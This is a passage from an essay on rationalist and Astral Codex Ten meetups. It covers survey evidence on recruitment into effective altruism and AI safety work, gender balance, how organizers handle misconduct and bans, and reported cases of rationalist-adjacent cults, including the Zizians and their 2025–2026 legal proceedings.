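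The EA Surveys, which began in 2014, are much larger and open to anyone, but they cover joining the movement rather than working on AI. They also suggest that personal contact matters. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 38.7% of respondents counted personal contacts among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, and 25.6% counted EA groups. Personal contacts were also the most common negative influence, at 13.2%, which supports the Yale organizer's worry about sending the wrong visitor.

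Willem Sleegers and David Moss found in *EA Survey 2022* that 36.8% of respondents considered an EA group important for getting involved in effective altruism. One of the researchers noted in the comments that more effective altruists had read a book about the movement than had attended a local group, yet respondents named groups as important considerably more often than books. This is fairly good evidence that the influence of groups isn't due only to how many people encounter them. Highly involved people were especially likely to mention groups, but people who like groups may be more likely to become highly involved.

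None of this measures LessWrong or ACX meetups. The closest figure is the share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through Astral Codex Ten, which rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024. That answer refers to Alexander's blog, so the rise isn't clear evidence that his meetups, which had grown to two rounds a year, introduced more people to the movement. A reader who learned of it from the blog would choose that answer even in a town with no meetup, while someone who heard about it from a stranger at an ACX meetup might choose "personal contact" instead.

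Most of the rise could come from a change in who answered the survey, rather than from the blog becoming more important. In 2024, 14.6% of respondents had found the survey through Astral Codex Ten. Without them, the share who first heard of effective altruism through the blog falls to 4.6%, almost the same as in 2022. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2022 figure may include readers who found that year's survey through the blog.

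People who came through the blog also tended to be less involved. The blog accounted for 11.9% of the less engaged respondents in 2024 but only 5.4% of the highly engaged, who were more likely to have come through a friend or an EA group. Adding a survey question about whether respondents had ever been to a meetup could show whether meetups help turn readers of the blog into people who change careers.

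### One meetup and a job

Suppose 100 longtime LessWrong readers each have a 10% chance of eventually taking a job in AI safety. They all attend one meetup, which raises their chances to 12%, and twelve of them take such jobs. All twelve can truthfully say they attended a meetup first, and some will remember it as what led them into the field. But it made the difference for only about two of them, and nobody, including the twelve, can be sure which two.

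The details of a case can make one explanation more likely. If a reader had ignored AI risk for years, met Shlegeris at a meetup, went to one of his workshops the following month and then joined MIRI, the meetup very probably mattered. If the reader had already applied to MIRI and spent the evening discussing housing policy, it probably didn't. Most cases lie in between, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. The reader might have met the same people at a conference a few months later. MIRI might also have filled the job with someone just as good, in which case the meetup had more effect on the reader's life than on the field.

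People can know the arguments about AI risk for years before acting on them, as the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson did. He started his blog in 2005 and was in contact with Yudkowsky, Hanson and their readers from about 2006, as he told the podcast AXRP (2023). They read each other's posts, and he knew that some of them considered the threat from AI overwhelmingly important. He did not go to work on AI safety at OpenAI until 2022. If he had attended a meetup in 2015, a list of careers that began at meetups might have included him, even though he had already known the arguments for about nine years and would not take the job for another seven.

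## Newcomers, women and misconduct in an open network

People don't need permission to attend a meetup, and they rarely need it to run one. Someone who discovered Alexander's blog a few months ago can fill in a form and soon be hosting thirty strangers. No central body chooses a group's members or trains its organizer, and nobody has clear authority over them.

An organizer still has a duty of care, which means taking reasonable steps to protect guests from foreseeable harm. A big convention can hire staff to do this, but at a meetup the organizer has to do it personally.

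### Who comes

Most guests are men. At the five meetups in the spring 2017 round that reported their guests' sex, between 78% and 100% were male, according to *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*. Mingyuan thought this roughly matched the blog's readership. If so, the meetups were no worse at attracting women than the blog was, but five reports from about 65 meetups is a small sample.

Alexander noted in *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* that the ratio of women to men among those who answered the 2019 organizers' survey was almost twice the ratio among readers. Most organizers could still have been men. If there were one woman for every nine men among readers, for example, doubling that ratio would make only about 18% of organizers women.

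Alexander also noticed that when he asked for a volunteer in a city with no regular group, a woman usually came forward. He guessed that the community was short of social initiative and that its women had more of it. He thought closer ties with effective altruists, who include more women, might help. A commenter with organizing experience said that the people who most enjoy arranging social events often think it presumptuous to put themselves in charge but are thrilled to be asked, which would partly explain why Alexander got volunteers.

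The evidence since then is mostly anecdotal. In 2023 somebody familiar with the meetups wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the events drew enough women, minorities, religious people and people over 65 that such guests didn't feel totally alone. A woman replied that rationalists did an excellent job of driving women away. She recalled a conversation at an elite university in which effective altruists had set out to estimate probabilities and ended up discussing whether spatial reasoning made men better at math. Another reader blamed the gender imbalance on the blog's subjects and suggested that its book reviews might attract more women, and the woman said the reviews had drawn her in.

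Skyler already surveys organizers after each round. Adding a question about how many guests were women would produce much better evidence than the five reports from 2017.

### New York's advice about women

Will Ryan's 2011 account of the New York group included advice on attracting women. The group had been almost all male until the previous autumn, when more women started coming. Ryan told organizers to try hard to find interested women early on, saying that a balanced group attracts more people of both sexes. He thought women would want to join if the members were "winning at life and having enough fun". He also advised organizers to be careful discussing touchy gender topics in front of newcomers. At first he linked to an article with "PUA" in its title, short for "pickup artist", a man who studies techniques for seducing women.

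One commenter objected that Ryan had reduced the whole problem to watching what one says. The commenter thought the passage implied that women dislike frank talk about social behavior, when it would be more accurate to say they dislike pickup artists, and suggested that rationalists consciously try to stop portraying women as silly, manipulative and fickle.

Others defended pickup techniques as useful knowledge about how people work, much like sales or marketing. A woman wrote that she had not noticed LessWrong readers alienating women, though she allowed that she might not be very observant. Critics replied that they objected to endorsing sexual manipulation, not to analyzing social life, and that people kept confusing the two. Ryan took the link down, saying that the article had not been about seduction but that he would not make that mistake again.

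A woman in the group gave the most practical advice. She recommended ordinary networking through friends and didn't think anyone had to "paint it pink". She had joined because a friend invited her, and at least one of the other women had come as a friend of a longtime member.

Inviting friends suits a group like New York's, which grew mainly through friends, but men with few female friends will have few women to invite. It also doesn't help a group find out why people leave. According to one member, some visitors stopped coming after one or a few visits and rarely explained why. The group could ask the women who stayed what they liked, but it had no good information about those who left.

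### "Even if you feel awkward about it"

Newcomers of either sex may wonder whether they will fit in. In 2017, several organizers feared that regulars would crowd newcomers out. They also had trouble with how much guests' knowledge varied, since some had been in the community for years and others had only just found the blog. Mingyuan wondered whether Alexander's readers should have groups separate from the LessWrong ones, but small cities had too few people for both.

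Alexander took a simpler approach, using the meetup listings to invite people to come "even if you feel awkward about it", even if they weren't typical readers, and even if they worried that people wouldn't like them. On his 2019 tour, many guests told him they had come only because of that sentence. He recommended that anyone planning a meetup, on any subject, include a similar sentence if it was true. One reader commented that the sentence always made them want to go, and that it had persuaded them that year too, before a scheduling conflict arose.

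Alexander heard mainly from people who had come, and some of them might have come anyway. With 180 cities in a round, it would be easy to test this by putting the sentence in a random half of the listings and comparing turnout. But the sentence takes no effort to include, and it probably helps, since so many people mentioned it unprompted.

A later invitation on Alexander's blog welcomed even people who "hate us and everything we stand for". A reader approved but wondered whether any such people had ever come.

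### Talking, setting conditions and banning

An organizer whose guest behaves badly can talk to them, set conditions for their return, ban them, or warn organizers in other cities. By 2011 the New York group had turned away one person, who had been drinking too much and disrupting meetups for several weeks. After several hours of discussion, the group asked the person to come only if sober, and they decided not to come back.

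This seems a fair way to handle it, since the condition addressed the behavior and left the choice to the person. But it took hours, even though the trouble had happened in front of everyone. If one guest accuses another of something that happened in private, the organizer may have two conflicting accounts and no witnesses.

In one dispute on LessWrong, someone who had organized meetups for three years offered to mediate. The mediator would talk to each side separately, ask what outcome they wanted, and repeat their account back to check for misunderstandings. The mediator would then look for a solution, perhaps with both sides together. This is a sensible way to settle a quarrel but is less suitable for harassment, because someone who never wants to see the other person again shouldn't have to negotiate over it. It also works only if both sides agree to take part.

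*magic words and performative utterances* argues that banning one jerk who won't follow the rules can make 50 other people much happier, while letting him stay will often quietly drive out 10 delightful ones. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument is persuasive because an organizer who bans someone has to face an angry person that same evening, while one who doesn't may never learn why three regulars stopped coming.

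According to the same argument, large groups need a way to handle complaints against their own leaders and guests of honor. Small groups need one too, because if a complaint is about a group's only organizer, there is nobody local to take it to.

The venue also affects whether an organizer can exclude someone. A host can refuse to let a person into their home, but a volunteer in a public park usually can't make anyone leave. Mingyuan suggested more private venues for groups that wanted to argue about politics without being overheard. However, a woman who knows nobody in the group may prefer to meet a dozen men in a café rather than in a private home.

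### What the coordinator can enforce

Complaints that local organizers can't handle may go to Skyler, whose main power is over the list. Skyler can decline to advertise an organizer's meetup and pass on warnings. But members who like their organizer can keep meeting without the list, and Skyler has no say over whom people invite to their homes.

The coordinator doesn't have a board either. When somebody referred to an "ACX Meetup Board", Skyler replied that if a board was making decisions about the meetups, someone should mention it. The other person had meant a community council, which some people called a panel, and admitted that "board" was a poor choice of word.

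Organizers who are supposed to enforce a ban may not hear about it, even when it comes from Alexander himself. He once banned a man from Slate Star Codex meetups and listed the ban in the blog's register, which went offline when he deleted the blog. He hadn't publicized the ban much because he was trying not to destroy the man's reputation. An organizer in Berlin said the emails he had seen about a later Meetups Everywhere round didn't mention any bans. He didn't think bans had to be public, but he thought organizers needed to know about them.

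A public ban would have told every organizer, but it would also have damaged the man's reputation among people who had no way to check the evidence. An email to organizers in 180 cities would probably not have stayed private. It may be better to tell only the organizers in places where the person is likely to turn up, and to explain what the person did and who investigated, so that each organizer can judge how seriously to take the warning.

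Organizers also have to decide how sure they need to be before banning someone. Someone banned from a monthly café meetup loses little, so it would be unreasonable to demand the proof needed for a criminal conviction. In Berkeley, where the same circle can include a person's employer, housemates and friends, a mistaken ban can do far more damage. But someone there with a genuine complaint has just as much to lose by leaving, so doing nothing can be equally unfair.

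### Whose advice to take

Skyler has argued that organizers should be more suspicious of advice about conflicts than of advice about venues or baking bread, because at least one side, and possibly every side, will suggest procedures that favor itself. New organizers are especially vulnerable to such advice. Some found the blog only a few months earlier, ran a decent first meetup that grew into a regular group, and then had to handle a conflict.

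Skyler therefore looked for advice outside the community. The most trusted source was a social worker Skyler had known for years, who had never heard of rationalists. Skyler also looked for anything that Toastmasters, the US Marines, Burning Man and the science fiction convention Worldcon all agreed on.

A critic thought this suspicion was too convenient, because an organizer who believes that people with opinions on procedure have bad motives can ignore all criticism and see anyone who objects as another saboteur. The critic wanted members to assume that organizers are "basically the KGB", and wanted organizers to adopt procedures that would work even if that were true. The critic also thought organizers should be able to judge a suggestion on its merits even if it came from their worst enemy.

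Skyler liked the ideal but knew perhaps ten people who could meet it, and only two of them had the time or interest to handle meetup conflicts. If guests are yelling that their political opponents should be killed, an organizer improves the meetup just by telling them to stop or leave.

The critic has the better argument when the complaint is about the organizer, because people can't rely on an organizer's good intentions to protect them from that same organizer. Skyler's view is more practical for everyday trouble. Skyler would not give up ten average meetups to prevent one where the host picks a bad time, turns up half an hour late and talks over everyone, and strict vetting of volunteers would probably mean many fewer average meetups. Harassment is a different matter, and Skyler is more concerned about the worse things that do happen.

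Handling all this is tiring even after years of practice. In *Irresponsible and Unreasonable Takes on Meetups Organizing*, Skyler blamed a sleepless night on "my least favourite thing to hear about a meetup I'm running".

### Does the community breed cults?

The most serious accusation is that the rationalist community produces cults. The religious scholar Greg Epstein has made this accusation against the community as a whole, citing the billions of dollars at stake and how radically its vision could change people's lives. Ozy Brennan, in the August 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, considers the community as a whole remarkably functional but counted perhaps half a dozen small groups within it that had developed very strange beliefs. Some of these groups had apparently done no harm.

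Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with such groups, including former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. They probably spoke more frankly than they would have to an outside reporter, but it is hard to be detached about former partners.

Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, taught that everyone is selfish and constantly deceives themselves and others. If a follower objected to something he had done, he would ask several other followers to speak to them. If three out of four of those followers thought he was wrong, he would send the fourth to speak to the person who had objected.

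Staff at Leverage Research lived together, dated each other and tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. They examined one another's minds in sessions that could last ten hours. Some came to believe that mental processes could pass from one person to another. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Rival factions eventually fought each other with occult rituals.

Brennan traces the problem partly to Yudkowsky's early essays, which seem to promise that people can learn to think well enough to solve their problems and help decide humanity's future. This appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, unemployed, or transgender and cut off from their families, and could barely afford a room in the Bay Area. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that members who felt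 secure enough to push back or leave had much better experiences.

Beliefs about AI can make this worse. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction but can't get a job preventing it may join any project that seems to help. Brennan wants rationalists to be honest about people's chances of working in AI safety and not to treat lives spent on other things as pointless. This advice matters for anyone who recruits at meetups, because most of the people they inspire will not get a job in AI safety.

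The essay's best evidence comes from comparisons. Leverage's research groups shared an employer, but those with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed more normal than those whose members spent their days analyzing each other. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also attracted depressed and unemployed idealists. One of them, Mike Blume, learned to program there and became less depressed. These cases suggest practical work protects people, although more stable people may have chosen more practical projects.

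It is much less clear that rationalists produce more of these groups than other people do. One interviewee suspected that they are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and bad workplaces are common everywhere, and cases that involve talk of demons attract more attention. Brennan has also suggested that the community attracts people who already distrust authority and like secret knowledge, in which case some of them might have joined a strange group anyway. To compare the rates, someone would have to count similar groups among, say, Bay Area meditators and startup employees, and adjust for the size of each population.

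### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists named after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom officials describe as their leader. They formed around the Bay Area rationalist community and then turned against its organizations. Anna Salamon, who wrote LessWrong's early guide to starting a meetup, has compared their beliefs to those of a doomsday cult.

News reports link the Zizians to six deaths in Pennsylvania, California and Vermont. The total seems to include Felix Bauckholt, whom Border Patrol agents shot, so it is probably not a count of murders by the group.

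Bauckholt and the agent David Maland died on 20 January 2025 during a traffic stop in Coventry, Vermont. Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut, who was driving, of killing Maland, and she could face the death penalty if convicted. She allegedly fired without warning, according to court records, but her lawyers dispute the official account of what led to the shooting. Agents had said they stopped the car because a database listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. The defense argued in a July 2026 filing that the agents already knew the visa was valid and had decided to use force to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" (NEPM, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). The case had not reached trial by late September, when the judge complained about slow progress and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

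In Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June 2026 with murdering her parents, Richard and Rita, who were shot at home on New Year's Eve 2022. The district attorney said there was no "smoking gun", but that shell casings from her backyard in Vermont matched those at the scene, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. He also said she had not acted alone. CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania* noted that Zajko had denied killing them in a 20-page handwritten letter the year before.

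As of mid-November 2026, LaSota had not been charged with any of the killings (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). She has pleaded not guilty to illegally possessing guns and ammunition, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She will represent herself in that case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

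Brennan is confident that the violence came from an unusual version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which Zizians should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it for years, so it may well have mattered. But Brennan also admits that the group's inner workings are hard to know because it has no former members to ask. No one can properly test a theory about why Youngblut fired at the agents until a court has established what happened.

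### What these groups have to do with meetups

Brennan's main examples are a festival camp, an employer, and a band of people with a shared ideology, none of which began as a city's meetup group in Brennan's account. Some members may well have attended meetups, since they moved in the same circles, but this wouldn't show that anyone recruited them there. Maximilian Snyder, who allegedly murdered Curtis Lind, a witness against several Zizians, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, which no organizer could have stopped him from doing.

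A monthly evening in a café also lacks most of the problems Brennan warns about. Guests go home afterwards to other friends, and the organizer is not their landlord, boss or therapist. A closer group can gradually develop these problems if members share a house, work together and spend their evenings analyzing each other's feelings. Friendships and group houses can help a local group last, so organizers have good reasons to encourage them. Brennan advises keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and having several friends who aren't rationalists.

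Brennan also asks rationalists to stay in touch with people whose groups seem to be going wrong, without attacking them or making them defend the group. Leverage's staff had to justify their employer whenever they went to a party, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people outside. A meetup organizer could isolate people in the same way by banning them for their associations. Someone who belongs to a strange group but behaves well at meetups may badly need somewhere else to go. If they start frightening the other guests, the organizer still has to ask them to leave.
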